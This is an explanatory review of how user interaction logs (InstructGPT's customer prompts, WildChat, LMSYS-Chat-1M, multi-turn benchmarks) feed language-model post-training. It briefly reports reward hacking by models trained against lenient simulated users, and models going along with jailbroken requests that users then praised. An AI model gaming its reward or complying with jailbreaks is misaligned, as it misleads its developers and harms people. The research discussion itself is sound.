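# Training AI on real user conversations: prompts, corrections and multi-turn traces

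## What an interaction trace is and why its distribution may matter

Companies that run chatbots and coding assistants keep logs of what people ask, what the system answers and what people do next. These products run on language models, which write text one fragment (a token) at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next fragment. A model first learns from a very large body of text. Its developer then trains it further to follow instructions and do useful work, a stage called post-training. Logs of real use can provide data for this stage, but research so far is mixed on how much they add to what a company could write or generate itself.

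Such a log is made up of *interaction traces*, or traces. A trace is the ordered record of one session, with the user's messages, the model's answers, its tool calls (commands to other software, such as editing a file or running a test) and the user's reactions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source programmers, with more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, and linked them to the code the programmers finally kept. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) draws on 20,574 sessions with the same elements.

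### One session, four kinds of training data

In an invented session, a programmer at a small shop asks a coding agent to make the sales report faster, without giving more detail. The agent stores a copy of the results so that the page loads at once, and reports success. The programmer replies that the page now shows yesterday's totals, so the agent deletes the stored copy and rewrites the database query instead. The programmer asks how long the report takes now, and the agent says about forty seconds. The programmer then decides that nobody needs the report on demand, and asks the agent to build it overnight and email it. The agent writes a scheduled job that emails only the programmer. In the fifth message, the programmer asks the agent to include the whole team, and in the sixth, to commit the code, which the programmer keeps unchanged. Each of the programmer's messages after the first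 is a *follow-up*.

A lab can train on this session by discarding the agent's answers and keeping only the prompts. The current model writes new answers, and a paid rater or an automatic test judges them. The trace then contributes the *prompt distribution*, which is how often each kind of request occurs, including vague requests and ones that undo an earlier request.

The lab can also keep the answers and train the model to imitate them. It then needs some way to tell good answers, such as the scheduled job, from bad ones, such as the stale copy.

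The user's judgement can supply it. A thumbs-up would count as *explicit feedback*, a judgement the user gives on purpose through a control. The programmer pressed no button, but the complaint about yesterday's totals is evidence against the first answer, and the kept code is evidence for the last one. This *implicit feedback* is easy to misread. The change of plan came right after a query that worked, and a careless scorer would mark the query down for it.

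The user's own turns are the remaining material. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained a model on the human side of conversations to make a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the person during training or testing. Skill at answering does not bring this ability with it. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, let eleven open models answer a question and then carry on writing in the user's role. Within one family, Qwen3.5, accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 41% for the smallest model to 96.8% for the largest, while the share of user turns that reacted to the answer stayed near zero. Random sampling, in place of the single most likely output, raised that share to 22% for one mid-sized model. (A finished sum leaves a real user little to say, so maths may be an unkind place to look.)

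To train on a trace, a lab has to cut it into examples. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses triples (x, y, o), where x is the history up to and including the latest user message, y is the answer, and o is the next user message. The invented session yields five triples, one for each answer followed by another user message. The triples overlap because each history contains all the earlier ones.

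### The training methods

*Supervised fine-tuning* is the imitation described above, in which training raises the probability of the recorded answer y, token by token, given the history x. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a basic pipeline that starts from a model trained this way. People then compare answers to produce *preference pairs*, each made up of two answers to the same context, with one marked as better. The lab uses these pairs to train a *reward model*, which scores answers as a stand-in for human judgement. In the final step, *reinforcement learning*, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A program can also do the scoring, for instance by running tests on code, which Lambert calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

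*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut that learns from preference pairs without a reinforcement learning stage. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here π is the *policy*, the model being trained, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer in a given context. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of this training, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference between the two answers. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

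Data is *on-policy* when the current version of the model being trained produced it, and *off-policy* when another model or an older version did. On-policy traces quickly become off-policy as the model is updated. WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, contains answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so Kleine Buening and colleagues were working off-policy when they trained Qwen and Olmo models on it.

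### Reward over a distribution

In simplified form, training looks for the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

The objective is the average score, under r, of the policy's answers to contexts x drawn from a distribution D. D gets less attention than r, perhaps because it is usually whatever dataset the lab already has.

Suppose a model scores 0.9 on first requests and 0.5 on corrections, and real use consists of 60% first requests and 40% corrections. Its average score in use is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, but its score on a test of only first requests is 0.9. These numbers are invented, though corrections are common in public logs. The mix of requests also affects where effort should go. Perfecting first requests would add 0.06 to the average, while raising the score on corrections from 0.5 to 0.7 would add 0.08, a gain the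 test of first requests would not measure.

The 60/40 split depends on the model as well as its users. If a new version of the model asks a question before it starts on a vague task, corrections might fall to 25% of messages. The average would then rise to 0.80 even if both scores stayed the same, though they probably wouldn't, since the remaining corrections may well be the harder ones. After the first turn, the context includes the model's own earlier answers, so D shifts whenever the model changes. For example, the complaint about yesterday's totals exists only because of the stored copy. A model that never stores the copy won't get that complaint, but it will get complaints about its own mistakes, which the log does not contain.

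Researchers in imitation learning, where a program copies an expert's actions, worked out the consequences well before chatbots. Suppose a learner has a probability ε of making a mistake at each step in the situations the expert encounters. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that the learner can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps when it acts for itself, because one mistake leads to situations the expert never showed it. At a 1% error rate over 20 steps, that is up to 4 mistakes, compared with 0.2 if errors were independent. Their remedy was to let the learner act, record what the expert would have done in the situations it reached, and retrain on all the data collected so far.

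Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, carry the argument over to dialogue. Let $\varepsilon_i$ measure how far the trained policy departs at turn i from the one that produced the logs, and let $R_{\max}$ be the largest reward a turn can bring. Over H turns, the two policies' total rewards differ by at most

$$R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

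In a six-turn session, a departure at the first turn counts six times, while one at the last turn counts once. Their example is a maths tutor that makes a small slip early on. The student objects or gets confused, and the tutor has no practice in recovering because its training histories all came from flawless expert sessions.

This is an upper limit on the damage, and real dialogue may not come close to it. In conversation, unlike on a racing track, the user can also say that something went wrong. How much that helps depends on how well the model handles corrections.

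The experiments support the argument, though the benefit depended on the task and the simulator. Wang and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on fixed histories and reached 85.0% on a tutoring test. When the model instead conversed with a simulated user, it reached 89.3%, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points over three runs. On document editing, the same switch reduced overlap with the target text from 33.8 to 26.1. Wang and colleagues warn that an untuned simulator tends to accept bad work, which encourages *reward hacking*, where the model raises its measured reward in a way its designers did not intend. With a simulator fine-tuned on recorded user turns, the scores were 91.5% for tutoring and 34.6 for editing. However, those recorded turns came from a larger language model playing the user, so the result is good evidence about the model's own histories but weak evidence about real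 people.

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, found the same advantage for self-generated conversations. Their 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained this way, beat a 70-billion-parameter one on long dialogues, again with a simulated user. On-policy histories also have a drawback when one model teaches another. According to *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026), the student's own histories are the relevant ones, but the teacher becomes unreliable when those histories are too unlike what it has learned.

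### The case for real traces

Whoever writes a training task normally knows what they want, but the programmer who asked for a faster report didn't quite know until they had looked at some answers. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper from Meta, that the most common recipe pairs fully specified tasks with an automatic checker and leaves people out, whereas real users start with vague requests, revise them midway and come back with counterexamples.

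Models perform worse when users reveal or change what they want over the course of a conversation. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) turned standard test questions into conversations in which the user holds back details, revises them and switches task. After six such changes, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on grade-school maths, and from 86% to 80% on fifty software repairs, a loss of three tasks. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested conversations in which the user suggests a change and then withdraws it, for example by ordering four bags, floating the idea of two, and then keeping the order at four. Eight models averaged 91.7% with the whole task in one message, 55.4% with the task spread over several, and 47.4% when the user also raised and withdrew a change. The models often acted on the withdrawn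 change.

How much such failures matter depends on the distribution of interactions. Baumann and colleagues sorted users into types that include "expert nitpickers", "vague requesters" and "mind changers". Mind changers account for only 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code, and 8.0% of the rest. A test with six changes in seven turns therefore measures a real behavior, but few programmers change their minds that often, and only logs can show how often they do.

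Logs also cover a wider range of people and requests than a lab's own staff would think of. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured the average difference in meaning between requests in three collections. WildChat scored 0.865, against 0.751 and 0.848 for two sets built for preference training. The second gap is small, and the measure would count junk as variety. The paper argues more broadly that real feedback arises during tasks people care about and changes as their needs change. A deployed model's logs also contain its own mistakes and real users' responses to them, so new traces are on-policy if the lab trains on them before the model changes much. The coding company Cursor also says that users are harder to simulate than computers.

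### The case against needing them

Real traces are noisy. A follow-up can reflect a bad answer, a change of mind or the user's own error, and Jin and colleagues found quality filtering essential. The users are also a skewed sample. SWE-chat covers programmers who work in public and opted in to recording, and roughly 69% of its data comes from one product, Claude Code. People who give up may not appear in the logs. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if a further 10% of sessions had been abandoned and were scored zero, average success would drop from 73.2 to 65.9 out of 100.

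Training on checkable tasks in constructed environments works. A lab sets up a code repository with a bug and a set of tests, the model attempts a repair, and a program grades it without needing to interpret a user's intent. Some of this skill carries over to conversation. When Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on single-message programming tasks, its score on a multi-turn programming test rose from 23.0% to 36.7%. But a 27-billion-parameter model gained less than a point from the same training, and its score fell from 34.9% to 27.1% on SWE-Together, a test researchers reconstructed from real coding sessions.

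Labs can also generate the conversations. Chen and colleagues recovered 10.8 points on average by training four models on synthetic dialogues with accepted and rejected changes. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) split maths problems into pieces, revealed them one message at a time, and trained each model to answer as it would have answered the whole problem at once. Five models reached 92–100% of their single-message performance without any real user's data. The test split problems the same way the training did, which favoured the trained models.

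The nearest thing to a direct comparison is an experiment by Li and colleagues. They turned checkable programming tasks into simulated conversations, with users modelled on real SWE-chat histories, and trained the smaller model on them. Its average over three tests rose from 21.0 to 34.0. They then removed one ingredient at a time:

| Training data | Average of three tests | SWE-Together alone |
|---|---|---|
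| Full recipe | 34.0 | 16.0 |
| Single messages instead of conversations | 28.2 | 15.9 |
| One fixed user prompt instead of users modelled on real histories | 32.0 | 13.8 |
| A language model's verdict instead of running the tests | 25.0 | 12.5 |

Running the tests raises the average score by nine points, and the real histories raise it by two. On SWE-Together, the benchmark closest to real use, conversations add almost nothing and the real histories add 2.2 points. With 109 tasks and one small model, this difference could be due to chance, and the user was again simulated.

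Two hypotheses remain open. Under the real-trace hypothesis, people's actual sessions contain situations that task builders leave out, in proportions they would not guess, and training on these sessions improves a model's general behaviour. Under the built-environment hypothesis, nearly all the improvement comes from checkable tasks and the model's own histories, invented users suffice for the rest, and logs add at most a better mix of prompts. The hypotheses predict different results when a lab replaces real traces with synthetic ones and real people judge the result. Simulated users cannot settle that question, so the cases since 2022 in which companies trained on what their own customers did are particularly important evidence.

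## InstructGPT: training on prompts from real customers

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had learned to continue text from the web, and it often treated a request as text to continue. When asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote three more story requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI retrained GPT-3 to do what people ask, partly on prompts its customers had typed. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT.

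### Collecting the prompts

At first OpenAI had few instructions to train on. Customers of its API, which lets outside programs send text to OpenAI's models, often gave GPT-3 half-finished documents, such as the start of a list of baby names. OpenAI therefore hired contractors, called labellers in the paper, to write the first prompts. Some of these were arbitrary tasks, some came with worked examples, and some followed uses customers had named when applying for access. In early 2021 OpenAI released a model trained on this material, and customers began sending it instructions. So the prompts customers sent already depended on the model, because people write differently to a system that follows instructions.

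The customer prompts all came from the Playground, a web page for trying out models. Each time users switched to an InstructGPT model, OpenAI alerted them that it might train on what they typed. OpenAI left out prompts from customers' finished products, where informed consent was harder to get.

OpenAI then removed near-duplicates, which it identified by their long shared openings, and kept at most about 200 prompts per user. It split the prompts into training, validation and test sets by user, so the test measured performance on requests from customers whose prompts were not in the training set. It also filtered personal information out of the training set.

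The first two steps change the distribution of prompts. A customer who sent the same template ten thousand times, with a new product name at the end, would have only a few prompts in the data. The resulting mix is probably better for learning general behaviour, but it differs from what a deployed model receives. The set for the last training stage averaged six prompts per customer, which implies about 5,000 customers.

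Labellers sorted the prompts by use:

| Use | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Generating text | 45.6% |
| Open questions | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarising | 4.2% |
| Classifying | 3.5% |
| Questions about a supplied text | 2.6% |
| Extracting information | 1.9% |
| Other | 3.5% |

About 96% of the data was in English. Even the chat prompts were single messages, in which the customer wrote a short dialogue and left the assistant's next line blank.

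### Where the prompts entered training

OpenAI used the three stages of the basic pipeline, and the share of real prompts grew from one to the next:

| Stage | Labellers' prompts | Customers' prompts | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer to each prompt |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of several answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

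In the first stage, only 11% of the prompts came from customers. The labellers' total is inflated, though, because OpenAI made several training examples from one instruction by varying the worked examples included with it.

In the second stage, 80% of the prompts came from customers. For each prompt, a labeller ranked four to nine model answers, which produced up to 36 preference pairs for training the reward model.

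Every prompt in the third stage came from a customer. The model answered a randomly drawn prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and the episode ended. Training maximised

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here D is the set of customer prompts and r is the reward model's score. The second term limits reward hacking by penalising the policy for drifting from $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, the model from the first stage. OpenAI ran 256,000 episodes, so each prompt came up about eight times.

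InstructGPT's training used customers' prompts but relied on labellers, not the customers, to judge the answers. About 40 labellers, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, guessed from the prompt alone what its author wanted, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeller's reading could differ from the user's intention, and that the customers were also a skewed group because OpenAI had admitted them from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

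### The comparison with FLAN and T0

Labellers compared responses to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included well-chosen examples. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full-size GPT-3.

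GPT-3 had no training in following instructions, so this result can't separate the effect of real prompts from that of instruction training in general. A second comparison, with models trained on FLAN and T0, comes closer to separating them. FLAN and T0 are collections of academic datasets, for tasks such as classification and question answering, with written instructions added. OpenAI trained a separate copy of the full-size GPT-3 on about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79%. When each model was compared with the 175-billion-parameter model trained by supervised fine-tuning alone, labellers preferred InstructGPT in 73.4% of comparisons, the FLAN model in 29.8% and the T0 model in 26.8%.

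Ouyang and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the prompt distribution. Academic datasets favour tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. The researchers also argue that it is hard for academic datasets to match the variety of real users' requests.

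This is plausible, but much more than the prompts differed. InstructGPT learned from answers that people had written to train it and then from a reward model, while the FLAN and T0 models only imitated the datasets' reference answers. The test prompts came from the same source as InstructGPT's training prompts, and the judges applied OpenAI's own idea of a good answer. The amount of data doesn't explain the gap, since the FLAN and T0 models saw far more examples than InstructGPT had prompts. OpenAI also picked the FLAN version and the T0 version that its reward model scored highest on validation prompts, which should have helped those models.

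Neither the common opponent nor the FLAN and T0 models had any reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning can't explain the common opponent's lead over them. But labellers had written 89% of the prompts used to train it, so its lead is weak evidence for the value of customers' prompts in particular. It is better evidence for training on open-ended tasks with purpose-written answers. A clean test would run all three training stages twice, once on customers' prompts and once on invented ones, and OpenAI reported no such test.

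Reinforcement learning on customer prompts made the models worse at several academic benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text reduced these losses, but InstructGPT still lagged behind GPT-3 on both. InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. OpenAI suspected that too few training prompts contained false premises. In a handful of selected examples, InstructGPT followed instructions in French and answered questions about code, both rare in its training data, which suggests that some of what it learned carried over.

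### What first prompts leave out

Each of InstructGPT's training episodes ended after one answer, so training didn't cover what happened after the model guessed wrong about a request. OpenAI told evaluators to count a clarifying question as helpful when a request was too confusing, but the episode ended before a user could answer the question.

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, first released in May 2025, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) measured how later models perform when a user gives a request in parts. They took about 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces called shards. One maths problem asks how much profit Josh makes if he buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%. In the split version, the user first asks about a friend's profit on a house, then gives the price, the repairs and the rise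 in value in separate messages. A model that answers after the second message has to guess the repair costs and the rise in value.

GPT-4o-mini simulated a user who had all the pieces of the instruction and revealed at most one per turn, choosing whichever best fitted the conversation. The conversation ended when the model being tested answered correctly or the pieces ran out, and the model's best attempt counted. This scoring favours the split version, since a model given the complete instruction gets only one attempt.

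The experiment covered 15 models, from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten runs of each instruction in each format. A control put all the pieces into one message as a list. The results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, out of 100, were:

| Task | Whole instruction | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
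| Calls to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Performance fell by an average of 39% across all models and tasks, compared with giving the models the whole instruction at once. The one-message control kept 95.1% of the original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop. o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which are built to reason at length before answering, did no better than the other models.

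Laban and colleagues then divided the loss into ability and reliability. For each instruction, they took the 90th percentile of the ten scores as the model's *aptitude*, roughly what it can do on a good run. *Unreliability* is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. A model that solves a problem in half its runs and fails in the rest has high aptitude and high unreliability. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. The models could usually still do the task, but their success varied much more from run to run.

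The paper traces this to models that answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on their own wrong answers. The models also neglect what the user said in the middle of the conversation. Removing the randomness from their word choice left unreliability at about 30 points, and warning them that the request might come in parts improved scores by only about 1%. Having the user repeat all earlier pieces at every turn recovered more of the loss, but not all of it.

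Real users may not reveal facts one at a time. But in a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting the instructions across two messages was enough to cause most of the drop in performance, although the instructions were unusually complex. Laban and colleagues also cite a study in which hired annotators were asked to give a chatbot complete problems but included every detail only 34% of the time.

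None of this proves that training on single prompts causes the failure, because the experiment did not include InstructGPT or vary how any model was trained. Two later papers disagree about the remedy. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that larger models alone will not solve the problem, and adds a second component that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions. The *Found in Conversation* training by Chen and colleagues closed most of the gap without one, which makes lack of practice with multi-turn conversations a credible cause, at least for models of up to 14 billion parameters.

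### Repeats on newer models

In a rerun by Laban's team, reported in February 2026, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some of the newer models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks.

In September, *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 627 of the split instructions. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, GPT-4o lost 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 21.1 and the small Qwen3-14B lost 22.4. These figures don't compare directly with the 39%, because the test scored only the final answer. But GPT-4o was also in the original experiment, and the loss for OpenAI's newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, was a little under a third smaller than GPT-4o's.

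Li and colleagues also replaced the models' earlier answers with the word "Acknowledged" and had the models write the last answer again. Scores rose by 22.3 points on calls to other software, so a model's earlier answers can mislead it. But scores fell by 13.3 points on Python, where earlier drafts were apparently useful.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) extended the test to ten models that look up documents before answering. Splitting the questions lowered answer quality by 11.7% on average, though Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points out of 100. Rewording the question lowered scores by about 5.8 points on average, while spreading it over several turns raised them by about 0.6, perhaps because each turn brought another search and another chance to answer. The 11.7% drop is therefore weaker evidence of a conversational failure than it first appears. All three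 repeats of the test predate the strongest models of late 2026.

The follow-ups in these tests came from a simulator working through a list. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used questions from real patients instead. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Patients' later questions may be harder than their first, which could explain part of the fall.

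## WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M: what users say after the first prompt

Most of the follow-ups in those tests came from simulators, partly because AI companies rarely publish what their users type. To study how real people respond to an answer, researchers have relied heavily on two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which each contain about a million conversations.

### Two free chatbots

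Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected the conversations in *WildChat* by offering free access to OpenAI's models in return for the logs. They put two chatbots, one running GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to accept an agreement on how the team would collect, use and share their data, and then confirm in a second window that the team could publish their conversations. Before release, the team removed the names, phone numbers and other personal details it could detect.

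*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains conversations from a website where people try out and compare models. Visitors could chat with a single model, two anonymous models side by side, or two models they chose. They gave consent by accepting the site's mandatory terms of use. Visitors could also vote for the better answer, but the dataset does not include the votes.

| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
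|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2023 to April 2024 | April to August 2023 |
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 |
| Separate IP addresses | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| Models | GPT-3.5 Turbo (76%), GPT-4 (24%) | 25 models, with Vicuna-13B in 49% of conversations |
| Languages | 68 | 65 |
| Messages in English | 53% | 78% |
| User messages per conversation | 2.54 | 2.02 |
| Tokens per user message | 296 | 70 |

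Zhao and colleagues made the language counts for both collections using the same method. Zheng and colleagues used a different detector and counted 154 languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Vicuna, an open model, appears most often in LMSYS-Chat-1M because it was the site's default.

WildChat's users found it through Hugging Face or links on Reddit, so Zhao and colleagues expect people from the technology world to be overrepresented. In a sample of opening prompts in English, though, 62% were requests for help with writing and only 7% were about code. Because users were anonymous, they probably made requests that they would not make under their own names. At least one of two automatic detectors marked 10.5% of user messages as toxic, and most of these were sexual. A few hundred people can shift these figures. For example, 211 users sent a total of 3,903 copies of one prompt, copied from the internet,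 for getting explicit stories out of the model.

LMSYS-Chat-1M drew mostly hobbyists and researchers who wanted to test the latest models. Coding and software are its most common topics, and some groups of prompts are so alike that a script probably submitted them. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the conversations as evaluation sessions, in which hostile and explicit prompts tend to come early. Someone who asks a trick question to see whether a model fails doesn't need the answer, so their next message is weak evidence of whether the answer was useful. The topics also differ between the two datasets. *WildVis* (2024) presents a tool for browsing both, and picks out a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and a cluster of requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat.

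Zhao and colleagues also tested how well WildChat covers the kinds of prompts found in other collections. They fine-tuned a copy of the same small Llama model on the opening prompts from each of several collections, then measured how well each copy predicted the prompts in the others. On two of the other collections, the WildChat copy did better than every copy except the one trained on that collection. This suggests that WildChat's prompts are broad, although its large size may have helped.

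Zheng and colleagues point out that the prompts can be useful even where the answers are poor, since a better model can write new answers.

### What people write next

Jin and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat into first requests and four types of follow-up. The last column works out each type's share of the follow-ups alone:

| Type of message | Example | Share of messages | Share of follow-ups |
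|---|---|---|---|
| First request | | 27.07% | |
| New request | "teach me speak english", after a question about dating | 40.40% | 55.4% |
| Re-attempt with feedback | "i said 2000 + word", after an essay | 26.51% | 36.4% |
| Re-attempt without feedback | "give me 20 more", repeated | 4.77% | 6.5% |
| Praise | "Thank you" | 1.25% | 1.7% |

The count seems to cover only conversations that went beyond one answer. About 59% of WildChat conversations ended after one answer, and the logs don't show whether those users were satisfied or gave up. Conversations in the whole collection average 2.54 user messages, so first requests make up about 39% of all user messages. If the follow-ups divide as in the table, re-attempts with feedback make up about 22% of all user messages.

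After the fifth turn, 83.15% of user messages are re-attempts with feedback. But few conversations last that long, and those that do are probably ones where the user keeps working on a single piece of text or code, so the figure describes persistent users better than typical ones.

For each follow-up, GPT-4o's instructions also supplied only that message and the first request of the conversation, without the model's answers. If a user changes the subject in the third message and corrects the model in the fourth, the correction looks like a new topic compared with the first request. GPT-4o could also mistake an ordinary question for feedback. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a user asks what wearing a hood signifies in an imaginary world, and then how its different social classes see the custom. They count the second question as feedback because it reveals what the user wanted to read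 about, but it could equally come from someone who liked the first answer and was curious.

Changes of plan have no separate category. They fall under new requests, which Jin and colleagues define to include a new topic, unrelated input or a substantially different version of the same task. The programmer who decided to have the sales report built overnight would be in this group, along with a user who typed "hi" and then asked for a poem. The 40.40% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often people change their minds.

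### Labelling feedback by hand

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read whole conversations and labelled every follow-up. They took their categories from a 2024 paper by Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, *Naturally occurring feedback is common, extractable and useful*. One category is positive feedback, meaning praise for the answer. The other four are negative:

- **Rephrasing:** the user restates the request in the hope of a better answer, as in "By house, I mean apartments, not condo".
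- **Make aware without correction:** the user points out that the answer is wrong and adds nothing more.
- **Make aware with correction:** the user also explains how to put it right.
- **Ask for clarification:** the user asks for information that the answer left out.

The last category is the hardest to defend as negative, since people also ask for more when an answer interests them.

The researchers labelled 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. Two of them independently labelled about half of these. They agreed fairly well on whether a message contained feedback, but less well when using all six labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 for sorting messages into positive, negative and none, and 0.60 for the full set of six labels.

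Feedback was far more common here than in Jin and colleagues' count, which found it in 36% of follow-ups. In the WildChat conversations, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, and so did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. The broad categories explain part of the gap, and the choice of conversations probably explains much of the rest. At least 29 of the 34 WildChat users wrote four or more messages, which is unusual for that collection. The LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations came from a set in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. Jin and colleagues' figure is probably closer to the usual rate, even though their labels were cruder.

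Labelling a million conversations by hand is impractical, so Liu and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, could do it. It found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it marked as feedback contained none. When choosing among all six labels, it was right 49% of the time, compared with 22% when it used the instructions from Don-Yehiya and colleagues. These scores are rough, since the reported accuracy is lower for the yes-or-no question (42%) than for the three-way one (55%), which is impossible if both cover the same messages. Even so, a training set built with such a labeller would miss most of the feedback and include many messages wrongly marked as feedback.

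### Why praise can mislead

Praise such as "great job" suggests that a user got what they wanted, but the request may still have been toxic. Liu and colleagues sampled three groups of 1,000 prompts from each of WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M: prompts whose answers drew praise, prompts whose answers drew negative feedback, and prompts chosen at random. In both collections, an automatic scorer rated the prompts that led to praise as slightly more toxic than the others.

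Researchers who read the prompts found that users tended to praise the model for going along with requests it should have refused. Many of the praised answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M followed *jailbreaks*, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, and the users offered praise to keep the model going. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would therefore reward some harmful ones.

The difference in toxicity was small, and GPT-4o-mini made many errors when it identified the groups. In the hand-labelled conversations, only about a quarter of what it marked as praise was praise. Random errors of this sort would normally make a difference look smaller rather than create one, so the true link may be stronger than the measured one.

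The evidence on prompt quality is less consistent. Liu and colleagues scored prompts on seven criteria, including specificity and how much problem-solving they required. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, prompts that led to praise averaged 0.18, against 0.31 for random ones. In WildChat, prompts that led to praise averaged 0.33, slightly above the 0.31 for random ones, because they scored very high on creativity. The meaning of praise seems to depend on who is using the chatbot and why.

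Refusals explain little of the negative feedback. They made up less than 3% of answers in every group, with no meaningful difference between the groups. Most complaints were about poor answers.

### Old models and short chats

The follow-ups in both collections respond to models from 2023 and early 2024. Jin and colleagues expect the shares to change considerably as models improve. They also think people will give more feedback once they know that models learn from it.

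A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but its newer data is less reliable. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, reports huge spikes in daily conversations and IP addresses late in that period. This traffic did not look like conversation, so the study avoided most of it by using only data from before September 2024.

The chats are also short and contain almost none of the work that agents now do. A chatbot on a web page couldn't open a user's files, run their tests or deploy their website, so its users had no reason to interrupt it halfway through a job.

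### Public logs of coding agents

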